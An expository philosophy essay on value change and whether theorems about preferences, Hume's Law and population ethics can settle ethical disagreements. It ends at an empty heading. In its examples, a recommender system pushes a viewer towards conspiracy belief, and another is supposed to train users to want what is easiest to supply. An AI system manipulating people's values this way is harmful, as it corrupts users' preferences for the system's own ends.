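# Can formal results settle disagreements about desirable value change?

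## What do people disagree about when they disagree about value change?

Value change is a lasting change in what a person or group cares about for its own sake. *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, by the philosopher Bykvist (2022), lists marriage, parenthood, war, illness, emigration and religious conversion among the events that cause it. People disagree about which of these changes are improvements, which are corruptions, and who may bring them about. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have applied theorems about preferences and models of people whose preferences shift to these disputes. Whether the mathematics can settle a dispute depends on what the dispute is about.

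A woman who grew up without religion joins a strict congregation at thirty and comes to care more about obeying God than about the career she used to live for. A student arrives at university fond of thrillers and football and leaves four years later preferring late Beethoven, with little to say to his old friends. A man watches home repair videos. A recommender system, the software that selects the next video, shows him increasingly strange material, and within a year he cares about little except exposing a conspiracy that does not exist.

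Two observers could agree on every fact about the convert and still disagree about whether her life is better now. Observers could also disagree about how she came to convert, whether members of the congregation patiently answered her questions for two years or cut her off from her friends until she gave in. And they could disagree about whose verdict counts: hers today, hers at twenty-nine, her family's, or nobody's.

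Whether a value change has a good outcome and whether it comes about in an acceptable way are separate questions. The student may have ended up with better tastes although his teachers shamed him out of the old ones, and the congregation may have dealt honestly with the convert and left her worse off. Here, a value change counts as legitimate if it comes about in an acceptable way, whether or not its outcome is good. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, mentions subliminal advertising that brainwashes people into wanting a silly gadget, and asks whether they benefit from getting it. This case troubles us mostly because of how people came to want the gadget. We would worry much less about someone who came to want it while browsing in a shop.

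The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes John Stuart Mill's proposal about who may judge. Mill thought that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that the "competent judges" are the people who have experienced both kinds. The student qualifies, since he knows both thrillers and Beethoven. Unfortunately, so does the conspiracy theorist, who has known both home repair and his new cause. The same entry also describes someone who lacks experience of the alternatives. An orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood may stay in the monastery or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of life outside. His choice is weak evidence about which life would suit him best, but it doesn't follow that anybody else may move him out. One can consistently hold a demanding, even élitist, view of the good life and still think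 that nobody may interfere with how others live.

### Changed values and new facts

Much of the formal work concerns preferences, which compare one thing with another. A preference is fundamental if it does not derive from another preference plus a factual belief. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, illustrate the difference with two lottery tickets. At first you don't mind which you get, but when you learn that the left-hand ticket has won, you prefer it. This new preference derives from your existing preference for winning and your new belief about which ticket won, so acquiring it is learning rather than value change.

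New information can also change a fundamental preference. Suppose a sociable man learns of a death from a letter and loses his taste for company. Nothing in the letter gave him a reason, given what he already wanted, to prefer solitude, so his case counts as value change even though new information caused it.

An observer can find it hard to tell which of a person's preferences are fundamental. One believer wants to do good, and obeys God because she thinks God commands what is good. Another wants above all to obey God, and does good because God commands it. The two may behave alike for decades. If our convert is like the first believer, her conversion may have changed her beliefs about what goodness requires but not her deepest concerns.

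The same doubt applies to the conspiracy theorist, where it matters in practice. Perhaps he always cared most about protecting his children and now believes that a cabal threatens them. Then his error is factual, and good evidence would in principle make him the person he was before. But if he has come to love the fight itself, refuting every claim in the videos could leave his values unchanged. People would then still disagree about him after they agreed on the facts.

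People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may change. A smoker may wish that she did not want cigarettes, and an idle man may wish that he liked work. The student had a meta-preference if he went to university hoping that it would change his tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) records that some philosophers take meta-preferences as grounds for criticising the preferences they are about. On this view, the smoker's craving is open to criticism because it conflicts with her wish not to have it.

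### Three accounts of the good life

Judging whether a change left someone better off requires an account of what makes a life good for the person living it. Philosophers usually distinguish three such accounts.

Hedonism identifies well-being with the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. A hedonist judges the convert's change by whether she enjoys her life more, and her new desires matter only through their effect on that. If the conspiracy theorist greatly enjoys his life, that counts in favour of the change, and only its later effects on pleasure and pain could count against it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experience she liked, such as writing a great novel, without her knowing it was unreal. Nozick thought plugging in for life would be a big mistake, and if he was right, something besides experience matters.

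Objective list theories hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want them. On this view, the conspiracy theorist has lost knowledge, and probably friends, regardless of how he feels. The verdict on the student depends on what belongs on the list and on how much appreciating Beethoven counts against the friends he drifted away from. Critics find the approach élitist and ask how anyone can decide what goes on the list. Defenders answer, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on well-being, that the rival accounts also rest on reflective judgement.

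According to the desire account, what is good for people is getting what they want, and most of its adherents add that fulfilling a stronger desire does more good. Heathwood explains that the account is attractive partly because it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. Economists were also drawn to it because pleasures are hard to measure, whereas anyone can observe choices, which seem to reveal what people prefer.

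Value change causes more trouble for desire theories of well-being than for hedonism or objective list theories. When someone's desires change, a hedonist can still measure well-being by pleasure, and a list theorist by the items on the list, but a desire theorist measures it by the very desires that have changed. Richard Brandt called this the "fundamental difficulty" for the theory. Heathwood's example is a man who for years wants to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but comes to dread it as the day approaches. It seems best for him to stay on the ground. But if he will then regret not jumping for decades, his earlier and later desires both favour the jump, while his desire on the day opposes it. Telling him only to satisfy his desires doesn't settle which ones he should follow.

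Bykvist illustrates the problem with numbers, where a higher number means the person favours something more strongly. In the example, someone has an adventurous youth and a quiet old age, and during each period favours that period over the other.

| | Attitude towards youth | Attitude towards old age |
|---|---|---|
| When young | 4 | 1 |
| When old | 1 | 2 |

Youth is the better period according to the top row, but old age is better according to the bottom row. One could reply that each verdict is correct relative to its own time. Bykvist objects that we then can't say whether the person is better off now than before, which is what we wanted to know about the convert. Consulting the desires people would have if they were fully informed doesn't help much either, since those can change too.

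A second difficulty is that satisfaction can rise because someone has planted desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that makes the addict wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, which is always at hand. A theory that adds up fulfilled desires implies that the addict gains every day, yet Parfit expected few people to accept the drug. A recommender that trained its users to want whatever it could supply most easily would also score well on this theory. One repair uses meta-preferences and counts only the desires that a person wants to have. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much, because it implies that people who live in the moment and never reflect on their desires all have worthless lives.

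The other accounts avoid this problem only in their purer forms. Hedonism has the problem if pleasure is whatever experience a person wants to continue, and so does a list theory that adds, as some do, that the goods on the list benefit only those who want or enjoy them.

### The formal vocabulary

A preference ordering ranks options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Say that our student, on arrival, ranks accountancy above law and law above philosophy. His ordering is complete if he can compare every pair of options. It is transitive if, given those two rankings, he also ranks accountancy above philosophy. Completeness is a demanding condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

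A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options, such as 3 for accountancy, 2 for law and 1 for philosophy. The numbers 90, 5 and 4 would do equally well, because only their order matters. Utility in this sense represents preferences the person already has, not pleasure or usefulness. If university reverses the student's ranking, his new utility function gives 1 to accountancy, 2 to law and 3 to philosophy.

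Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between utilities begin to matter. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. In an example from Strohmaier and Messerli, an applicant has a 40 per cent chance of a university place. Applying and getting in has utility 20, applying and being rejected has −10, and not applying has 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she should apply. If she cared less about university, so that getting in had a utility of only 10, the expected utility would be 4 − 6 = −2, and she would not apply. But she would also not apply if her values stayed the same and she learned that her chance was only 30 per cent, since 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × (−10) = −1. Someone who saw only that she did not apply could not tell whether her values had changed or she had learned that her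 chance was lower.

An axiom is an assumption that a proof starts from. In this field, axioms are often requirements of rationality or morality, and transitivity is a standard one. The usual argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and thirty cents less.

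A theorem is a statement that follows from axioms by logic alone. For example, if someone's strict preferences are transitive, and she never prefers each of two things to the other, then she cannot, like the collector, prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she must also prefer A to C, so she cannot prefer C to A.

A model is a simplified mathematical description used to work out consequences. Bykvist's table models a life using two periods and four numbers. He concedes that it is unrealistic but considers its simplicity a virtue because it isolates the problem. Other researchers have modelled a recommender system's pull towards conspiracy theories almost as simply.

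### Kinds of formal result

Representation theorems show that a certain piece of mathematics can describe any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. In the simplest theorem, complete and transitive preferences over a finite list of options always have a utility function. One such function assigns each option the number of options on the list, itself included, that it is at least as good as. The student's 3, 2 and 1 came from this method. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, extended the idea to gambles. If a person's preferences among gambles satisfy some additional axioms, we can assign utilities to the outcomes so that she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

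An impossibility theorem shows that no rule or theory can meet every condition on some list. Imagine a woman choosing between three jobs, who cares about pay, interest and free time. On pay she ranks them A, B, C; on interest B, C, A; on free time C, A, B. If she goes by the majority of these considerations, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which puts her in the stamp collector's position. Steedman and Krause proved in 1986 that any rule that always combines such considerations into a complete and transitive overall ranking must violate at least one of four conditions, each plausible at first sight.

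Possibility theorems, by contrast, show that something does meet the conditions. If the woman's considerations never conflict, a suitable rule is to rank one job above another whenever at least one consideration favours it, and otherwise to rank them equally. The resulting ranking is always complete and transitive. Theorists often reach a possibility theorem by weakening one condition in an impossibility theorem or, as here, by restricting the cases to which the rule must apply.

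In a simulation, researchers write down how each part of a model behaves, usually as a computer program, and run it to see what happens. In Cohen and Axelrod's early study of changing preferences (1984), an agent adopted a policy, observed the results, and revised both its beliefs and its preferences in response. It achieved more than an agent with fixed preferences over a wide range of settings. A simulation covers only the settings that researchers chose to run, unlike a theorem, which covers every case that satisfies its axioms.

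## What can a proof establish about what ought to be?

Hume's Law is the claim that purely descriptive premises never entail a normative conclusion, meaning one about what is good, right or rational. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, the logician Russell quotes the 1739 passage that gave the claim its name. David Hume noticed that moral writers would spend a while describing what is and is not true of God or human affairs, then suddenly put an "ought" in every sentence. He wanted them to explain how they could deduce "ought" statements from "is" statements. If Hume's Law is true, no list of facts about our convert, however long, entails that she ought to leave her congregation.

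In 1960 Arthur Prior used elementary logic to construct a counterexample to Hume's Law, which Pigden (2025), reviewing Russell's book *Barriers to Entailment*, presents as a dilemma. From the fact that tea-drinking is common in England, it follows that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders ought to be shot, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is. If this "or" statement is normative, Prior has derived a normative conclusion from a fact. If it is descriptive, then it and another descriptive premise, that tea-drinking is not common in England, together entail that all New Zealanders ought to be shot. So Hume's Law fails however we classify the "or" statement.

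### The barrier theorems

Prior's trick also works against claims that hardly anyone doubts. Russell and Restall (2010), in *Barriers to Implication*, list three: that no general statement follows from particular ones, that no statement about the future follows from statements about the past and present, and that no statement about what must be so follows from statements about what is so. Yet "Moore was an Apostle", which is about the past, entails "Either Moore was an Apostle or a climate catastrophe will kill billions", which is partly about the future. Russell and Restall concluded that these three claims, and the claim that no "ought" follows from an "is", needed careful restatement, and they looked for definitions under which they could prove all four.

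The definitions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. A model, in the logician's sense, contains a set of worlds, one of which counts as actual and some of which count as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true in a model if people keep their promises in all its ideal worlds. Changing only which worlds are ideal can make this sentence false, because the new ideal worlds may include one where people break their promises. The same change cannot make "Tea-drinking is common in England" false, so that sentence is descriptive.

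In their 2010 version, Russell and Restall counted a sentence as normative only if, in every model where it was true, changing the ideal worlds or adding new worlds could make it false. Prior's "or" statement is then neither descriptive nor normative, because changing the ideal worlds can make it false where tea-drinking is rare but not where tea-drinking is common. Their theorem covered only inferences from descriptive sentences to normative ones, so Prior's example no longer refuted it.

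Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell’s “Barriers to Implication”*, objected that this left out too much. "If Jane is a citizen, she ought to vote" is logically equivalent to "Jane is not a citizen, or she ought to vote", so it too was neither descriptive nor normative. The same was true of "Every citizen ought to vote", which is clearly a moral claim. The theorem would also not have covered a principle such as "anyone whose friends pressured her into new values ought to get a chance to reconsider them". Vranas also argued that "this is necessary", a descriptive sentence, entails "this is obligatory", a normative one, because whatever is true in every possible world is true in every ideal one. Russell and Restall had used a formal language that could not express necessity, but Vranas thought they needed to give a proof for a language that could.

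Russell's later version uses a weaker definition, on which a sentence is normative if there is at least one model where it is true and where changing the ideal worlds would make it false. Every sentence is therefore either normative or descriptive, and both "Every citizen ought to vote" and Prior's "or" statement are normative. With this definition, the theorem needs an exception. Russell proves that a normative conclusion does not follow from descriptive premises unless, in every model where the premises are true, the conclusion stays true however we change the ideal worlds.

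The proof is short. Suppose the exception does not apply. Then the premises are true in some model, and we can change its ideal worlds so that the conclusion is false. The premises are descriptive, so they stay true after the change. The changed model has true premises and a false conclusion, so the conclusion does not follow.

Prior's first inference falls under the exception because, given that tea-drinking is common, the "or" statement is true whatever the ideals are. His second inference has a normative premise, the "or" statement itself. The exception also covers the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, which George Mavrodes used against Hume's Law in 1964. If no possible world contains a certain act, no choice of ideal worlds can make it obligatory. Russell compares these cases to sentences containing "I". A speaker usually cannot infer who she is from facts stated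 without "I", but if everyone in the room is a doctor, each person there can conclude "I am a doctor".

Any valid inference from descriptive premises to a normative conclusion falls under the exception, since changing the ideals never makes the premises false, and the conclusion is true whenever the premises are. One might therefore call the theorem trivial. Humberstone reports in *A Farewell to Fragility* that Russell replies in her book that Hume's Law was always an intuitive principle, which people could grasp without mathematical training, so an easy proof counts in its favour. The theorem is also useful, because it implies that if some "ought" follows from the facts alone, it holds whichever worlds are ideal. Suppose two people agree on all the facts about the convert, but one thinks the ideal worlds are those where she leaves and the other thinks they are those where she stays. "She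 ought to leave" is false by the second person's ideals, so it cannot follow from the facts they share.

The theorem also applies to theorems about value. On Russell's definition, no logical truth is normative, because a logical truth is true in every model. If a proof is valid, the statement "if these axioms hold, so does this conclusion" is a logical truth, even when every axiom is a moral principle. Someone who accepts the proof therefore takes a moral position only when she also accepts the axioms.

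Critics mostly dispute the definitions. Humberstone points out that Hume's Law was originally about individual premises, whereas Russell now asks whether a whole set of premises is descriptive. For example, the set containing "tea-drinking is common" and Prior's "or" statement counts as descriptive, although its second member is normative. Toomas Karmo had earlier proposed classifying sentences relative to a world, so that Prior's "or" statement would be descriptive if the English do drink tea and normative if they don't. Russell rejects this because she thinks whether a sentence is normative depends on its meaning, which does not vary with whether the English drink tea.

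Pigden's 1989 proof treats Hume's Law as a case of the general rule that nothing comes out of a valid argument that did not go in. In Prior's first inference, one can replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs" and the inference remains valid, so its validity doesn't depend on the moral words. Russell objects that Pigden must then deny that there is a logic of "ought". Pigden nonetheless calls her book brilliant, though he warns against reading too much into it. He argues that nobody infers from the barrier between past and future that statements about the future are neither true nor false, and that the barrier between "is" and "ought" likewise gives no support to the view that moral claims lack truth values. There may be a fact about whether the convert's life improved, but one can't deduce it from other kinds of fact by logic alone.

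### Confidence and doubt

In a valid argument, the conclusion must be true if all the premises are, so its probability is at least as high as the probability that all the premises are true. If three independent premises are each 90 per cent likely, the probability that they are all true is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, and the conclusion is at least that likely. By the same rule, a reader who gives the conclusion a 5 per cent chance can give at most a 5 per cent chance that all the premises are true, though she cannot tell from the argument's validity which premises to doubt.

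Here is a short argument about value change:

1. Every change that a person later endorses is an improvement.
2. Successful indoctrination produces a change that the person later endorses.
3. So successful indoctrination produces an improvement.

The argument is valid, and its second premise is close to true by definition, because if the members of a cult come to regret what the cult did to them, the indoctrination has not fully succeeded. Readers must therefore either accept the conclusion or reject the first premise. Most reject the premise, because they are much surer that indoctrination can make people worse than that later endorsement always marks an improvement. On a second look, they can also see what is wrong with the premise. The indoctrinated person judges the change by the values it gave her, and she would probably have approved of the opposite doctrine if she had been taught it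 instead.

A reader who is convinced that each person is the only judge of her own values may instead accept the proof's conclusion that successful indoctrination is an improvement. This reader makes no logical mistake. The majority accept the same proof but use it to refute its first premise.

### Symbols and their moral readings

A defender of the first premise might restrict it to changes that the person would still endorse after learning exactly how they came about. This is more plausible, but it undermines the second premise, because some people who are happy with their new beliefs would be appalled to learn how their teachers had isolated and exhausted them. If "endorse" has this stronger meaning in the first premise but the weaker one in the second, both premises seem plausible, but the argument is no longer valid.

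A logician could write *E* for "the person later endorses this change", but the symbols would look the same if *E* stood for something else. One can check that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones without knowing what *E* stands for. To learn anything about indoctrination from the proof, one has to say what *E* stands for and defend the premises on that reading.

The same gap appears in the Pareto principle, a standard axiom of welfare economics. In one common version, a change is an improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Hockett (2008), in *Pareto versus Welfare*, objects that "better off" has no definite meaning until someone supplies a standard, and that most economists take it to mean "gets more of what she prefers". He finds more hidden judgements in social welfare functions, formulas that turn facts about individuals' preferences into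 an evaluation for society. Whoever writes one must decide whose preferences to include and how to combine them. Most theorists leave out animals, for example, which is a moral decision that is not visible in the finished formula. If a person's values change, the theorist must also decide whether to include her earlier preferences, her later ones, or both.

### What a proof can still do

A proof can refute a view by showing that it is inconsistent. Take the view that every endorsed change in values is an improvement. If someone moves from values A to values B, then back to A, and endorses both changes, the view implies that B is better than A and A is better than B. Anyone who thinks that two things cannot each be better than the other must reject the view. A defender could avoid the contradiction by making "better" relative to a time, but Bykvist's objection to that reply applies here too.

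Writing out a proof can also expose a hidden premise. The argument "She is happier now, so her conversion was good for her" isn't valid without something like hedonism, or at least the claim that in her case nothing lost outweighs the added happiness. Two people who had been arguing about how happy the convert is may discover that they agree on this but disagree about whether happiness is enough to make the conversion good for her.

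A proof can show what someone must accept or give up to keep a commitment. Some philosophers hold that moral facts depend on what a group of well-informed, impartial, idealised advisers would prefer. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks what follows if these advisers disagree. He assumes that there are at least three options and that the advisers may rank them in any logically possible way. The moral ranking may have gaps, but it must respect two versions of the Pareto principle, count all advisers equally, and compare any two options only by how the advisers rank those two. Only the unanimity rule meets all these conditions. It ranks two options only when the advisers agree about them. If some advisers preferred the convert's old life and others her new one, neither life would be morally better, and they would not be equally good either. Someone who finds this unacceptable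 has to drop a condition or explain why ideal advisers could not disagree so widely. Philosophers use theorems in the same way in population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes.

Finally, a proof can show that two views agree in practice. Suppose that, among the lives open to the student, he prefers one to another exactly when it would give him more pleasure. Then a hedonist and a desire theorist must rank those lives identically, and they can give him the same advice without settling what well-being is. They may disagree once the supposition fails, for example if university teaches him to care about difficult music that he doesn't much enjoy.

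### Where economists get their value judgements

Economists have used formal methods to evaluate policies for about a century, and they disagree about whether they make value judgements themselves in doing so. *A Concept of Progress for Normative Economics* (Mongin 2006) defines normative economics as the study of methods and criteria for evaluating economic states of affairs, and deliberately leaves open whether economists endorse the evaluations or only explore ways of making them. Economists in the "new welfare economics" of the 1930s to 1950s tried to keep their value premises few and visible. They relied heavily on the Pareto principle and officially left the distribution of income to politicians, moralists, or economists acting as citizens. One of their main theorems states that, under mild conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome where nobody could gain without somebody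 else losing. The theorem is a mathematical result about markets, and concluding that the outcome is good requires a further premise, since such an outcome can leave some people destitute.

Mongin also shows how experts can misjudge what a theorem has refuted. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved an impossibility theorem about combining individual rankings into a social one, and he and his followers convinced most economists that it had revealed a hidden contradiction in the new welfare economics. Mongin considers this argument ill-conceived, but he thinks the economists who accepted it still made progress by moving to Arrow's own field, social choice theory. The new theory handled the old theory's main problems, solved one that the old theory had left unsolved, and raised and solved a new one.

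Adler is more definite about where the value judgements come from. Social choice theory, he writes, can show which axioms are consistent with one another, but the reasons for adopting them come from ethics, political or social theory and practice, or theories about the nature of moral facts. He traces work on social welfare functions to two normative premises. One is that an outcome is morally better if it is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The other is that people are better off when they get what they prefer, once we have "laundered" their preferences by asking what they would want if they were rational, well informed and concerned with their own interests. Nobody can prove either premise within social choice theory. Laundering matters especially for value change, because the convert's new preferences may pass or fail depending on how we describe a rational and informed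 version of her.

Other theorists think that some axioms are secure enough to settle a dispute. Hockett, who disagrees, reports that many economists and legal scholars regard the Pareto principle as a reasonably undemanding condition on any social evaluation. They argue that it is wasteful to refuse to help somebody when nobody would be made worse off. John Harsanyi used a Pareto condition and axioms of rational choice to argue that social welfare is a weighted sum of individual utilities. If an axiom is more certain than any judgement that conflicts with it, people should accept what follows from it, even if they dislike the result. Some axioms do meet this standard. Hardly anyone would give up the assumption that if one life is better than another, the second is not also better than the first.

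The Pareto principle may be nearly as safe while people's preferences stay fixed, but it is much less safe when they change. Imagine a town where everybody prefers football in the square to concerts. The council runs a music course, and afterwards everybody prefers concerts. Replacing the football with concerts makes every resident worse off by their old preferences and better off by their new ones, so whether the replacement is better or worse under the Pareto principle depends on which preferences we apply it to. Two residents can therefore both accept the principle and still disagree about whether the course corrupted or improved the town's taste.

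## Does an impossibility theorem end an ethical argument?

An impossibility theorem, like any other valid proof, leaves people to work out which of its assumptions to give up. The argument would end if they agreed on which condition was least plausible and dropped it. We can check whether this happens, because philosophers and economists have studied such theorems in population ethics and voting theory for decades, and computer scientists have studied one about risk scores since 2016.

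### Parfit's mere-addition argument

The best-known problem in population ethics is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives were barely worth living. Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare must accept this claim, since the welfare of enough people with such lives adds up to more than any fixed total.

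Parfit also found an argument that leads towards the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming that totals matter. Let welfare be a number for how good a whole life is for the person living it, with zero for a life that is neither good nor bad for her. A simple version of the argument compares three populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 people at 10 | 1,000 | 10 |
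| A+ | 100 people at 10, 100 people at 2 | 1,200 | 6 |
| B | 200 people at 7 | 1,400 | 7 |

The step from A to A+ leaves the original 100 people as they were and adds 100 others whose lives are worth living. According to the Mere Addition Principle, this does not make the population worse. The step from A+ to B keeps the number of people the same, raises average welfare and removes the inequality. According to the Non-Anti-Egalitarianism Principle, this is an improvement. Suppose B were worse than A. Since A+ is worse than B, A+ would also be worse than A by transitivity, which contradicts the Mere Addition Principle. Therefore B is not worse than A.

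That result is easy to accept, because a life at 7 is still good. But the same reasoning applies if we add 99,900 people at welfare 1 to A. The average falls to about 1.01, so 100,000 people at 1.1 would be better than the enlarged population, and therefore not worse than A. By adding more people at lower levels, we can bring the final level as close to zero as we like.

Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, replaces "not worse" with the stronger claim "better" by letting the original people gain too. He starts with one million people at welfare 100, raises them to 101, and adds 99 million people at 1. The original people are better off and the newcomers have lives worth living, so he counts this as an improvement. The average is now 2. Putting all 100 million people at 3 makes them equal and raises the average, which is a second improvement. So 100 million people at 3 are better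 than one million at 100.

### Arrhenius's theorems

Many philosophers and economists responded by giving up the Mere Addition Principle. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proposed subtracting a fixed "critical level" from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 5, A is worth 500, A+ is worth 200 and B is worth 400, so A is the best of the three. Every life below 5 lowers a population's total, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion.

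Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, objects that such a theory can imply that it is better to add miserable people than to add people whose lives are worth living. With the same critical level of 5, adding 100 people at welfare 2 lowers a population's value by 300, while adding ten people at −10 lowers it by only 150. Arrhenius calls this the Sadistic Conclusion. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, thought the name was unfair because people who hold the theory would regret that the miserable lives existed, but he could not see how the theory could be true.

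A theory by the economist Yew-Kwang Ng has the same problem. Ng multiplies average welfare by a number that grows more and more slowly as the population grows, so extra people matter less when there are already many. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a welfare of 100. Ng's formula gives about 92 if we add two people at +1, but about 94 if we add one person at −1.

Arrhenius proved that these failures were not bad luck. His theorem of 2000 shows that any theory that ranks all populations by welfare and meets three modest conditions implies the Repugnant Conclusion, the Sadistic Conclusion, or a preference in some cases for an unequal population over an equal one of the same size with a higher average. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, replaced these conditions with five that he considers harder to deny. In slightly simplified form, they are:

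- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than everyone in the other, then the equal population is better.
- General Non-Extreme Priority: for some number *n*, *n* people with very high welfare and one person at any given level are at least as good as *n* people with very low positive welfare and one person slightly above that level, whoever else exists.
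- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one of the best-off people does not make things worse if it brings enough of the worst-off up to that person's new level.
- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of people with negative welfare such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them.
- Weak Quality Addition: whoever else exists, there is some number of excellent lives and some number of terrible ones such that adding the excellent lives is at least as good as adding the terrible ones together with any number of lives barely worth living.

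Weak Quality Addition replaces the condition, used in earlier theorems, that the Repugnant Conclusion be avoided. Someone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion could still hold that 100 people at welfare 10 are better than 100 people at −10 together with 3,000 people at 1. If we rank by total welfare, the second population ranks higher, with 2,000 to the first's 1,000, even though it contains 100 terrible lives. Arrhenius calls the general form of this verdict the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

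The proof derives opposite verdicts about two populations. One is mixed, with many excellent lives and some bad ones. The other is drab, with a vast number of people at levels 1 and 2, the lowest positive levels. The proof starts with the mixed population and replaces the people with bad lives by a huge number of people at level 1. By Weak Non-Sadism, the result is at least as good. The proof then lowers the excellent lives one small step at a time, each time raising enough people from level 1 to meet them, until everyone above level 1 is at level 2. The result is the drab population, which by Non-Elitism is still at least as good as the mixed one.

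We now start again with the mixed population, lowering some of the excellent lives to level 3 and raising all the bad ones to level 3. If enough people lose, General Non-Extreme Priority implies that this is no improvement. Next, we replace the remaining excellent lives with a much larger number at level 3. Weak Quality Addition, together with General Non-Extreme Priority, implies that this is no improvement either. Everyone is now at level 3, and we can choose the numbers so that this population is as large as the drab one. Egalitarian Dominance then implies that it is better than the drab population, so the mixed population is better too. But the drab population was at least as good as the mixed one, so the five conditions contradict each other.

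### Replies to the theorems

Huemer responds by accepting the Repugnant Conclusion, which he describes as "one of the few genuine, nontrivial theorems of ethics discovered thus far". He grants that we can sometimes rationally reject a compelling argument because its conclusion is absurd, as when someone knows that things move but cannot find the flaw in Zeno's paradoxes. But he gives five signs that we should revise an intuition instead: it conflicts with firmer and widely shared intuitions, we can explain how a bias might produce it, several independent arguments count against it, nothing else supports it, and the contrary view has a natural explanation. He thinks the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion shows all five. For example, people comparing the two worlds may be considering which one they would like to live in, and nobody can picture the difference between a million and a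 billion lives.

The difficulty of imagining large numbers is a reason for doubt, but it also affects judgements about Non-Elitism and General Non-Extreme Priority, which may involve enormous numbers of people too. Huemer also suggests that his reasoning supports ranking populations by total welfare. Anyone who accepts that ranking must also accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion, and many people who could tolerate a drab world would not accept one that also contained lives of torment.

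A few philosophers, including Larry Temkin, suggest that "better than" is not transitive, which would let them keep every comparison in the proof. Huemer replies by supposing four unrelated things, where A is better than B, B is better than C, C is better than D, and D is better than A. A and C together should then be better than B and D together, because A is better than B and C is better than D. But B and D together should also be better than A and C together, because B is better than C and D is better than A. Arrhenius adds that giving up transitivity would only move the problem. He has restated the theorems in terms of what people ought to choose, without using transitivity, and they then describe situations where every available act is wrong.

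The theorems also assume that one can get from any level of welfare to any other in a finite number of slight steps. Arrhenius (2022), in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, finds this hard to deny, because each step could be a minor pain or the loss of a minute or two of life. But someone who thinks that losing the last trace of love or understanding is never a slight loss can deny it, and some philosophers have explored this response.

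Others accept that some populations cannot be ranked against each other. Arrhenius conceded that his 2000 theorem assumes every pair of populations is comparable, but he asked what, apart from values other than welfare, could make a population of excellent lives incomparable with a drab one. The 2011 theorem does not need this assumption, so anyone who appeals to incomparability must now say which of the five conditions fails because of it.

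Parfit thought that Einstein and Bach could be imprecisely equal in genius, and that this would remain so even if we knew all the facts. It would be strange to say that they were exactly equal. Imprecise equality is not transitive. Einstein and Mozart might be imprecisely equal, and so might Mozart and Bohr, although Einstein was greater than Bohr. If B is imprecisely equal to A+ rather than better, then B can be worse than A even though A+ is not.

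Parfit first suggested that populations are only imprecisely comparable when they differ in size. That wouldn't have helped with A+ and B, which both have 200 members. After Arrhenius criticised the idea, Parfit revised his paper to attribute the imprecision to a conflict between values. B has more equality and more total welfare than A+, but the best things in life are worse in B. Arrhenius replies by describing a life of sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering. Such a life is barely worth living, but the best things in it are as good as those in an excellent life. So a sequence can lead from excellent lives to barely worthwhile ones without losing any of the best things, in which case Parfit's conflict never arises. *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the Slightly Less Repugnant Conclusion* (2018) similarly argues that Parfit's view still implies a conclusion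 nearly identical to the one he wanted to avoid.

Knutsson (2024) rejects the theorems' conditions. He holds that one person's happiness can never make up for another person's misery, and that positive welfare does not exist. He considers General Non-Extreme Priority immoral because it requires that, if enough people gain greatly, it is acceptable for someone in misery to be slightly worse off. By his count, four of Arrhenius's six theorems assume that such trades can be acceptable, and the other two compare higher with lower levels of positive welfare, so none of them is a problem for his view. He accepts that the best possible population is an empty one, though many philosophers would treat this implication as a refutation. He also suspects that people who find population ethics unsolved are more likely to work on it. If he is right, specialists' agreement that the conditions are obvious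 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The most drastic response is to doubt ethics itself. Arrhenius writes that, if a justified morality must be consistent, his theorem seems to force us to conclude that no moral theory can be justified. The proof alone doesn't establish this. If five claims can't all be true, a consistent person can't be more than 80 per cent confident in every one of them, but she can be almost certain of four and reject the fifth. Egalitarian Dominance, for example, is much harder to doubt than Weak Quality Addition. The theorem would support general scepticism only if we also had no good reason to doubt one condition more than another.

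### What 29 authors agreed on

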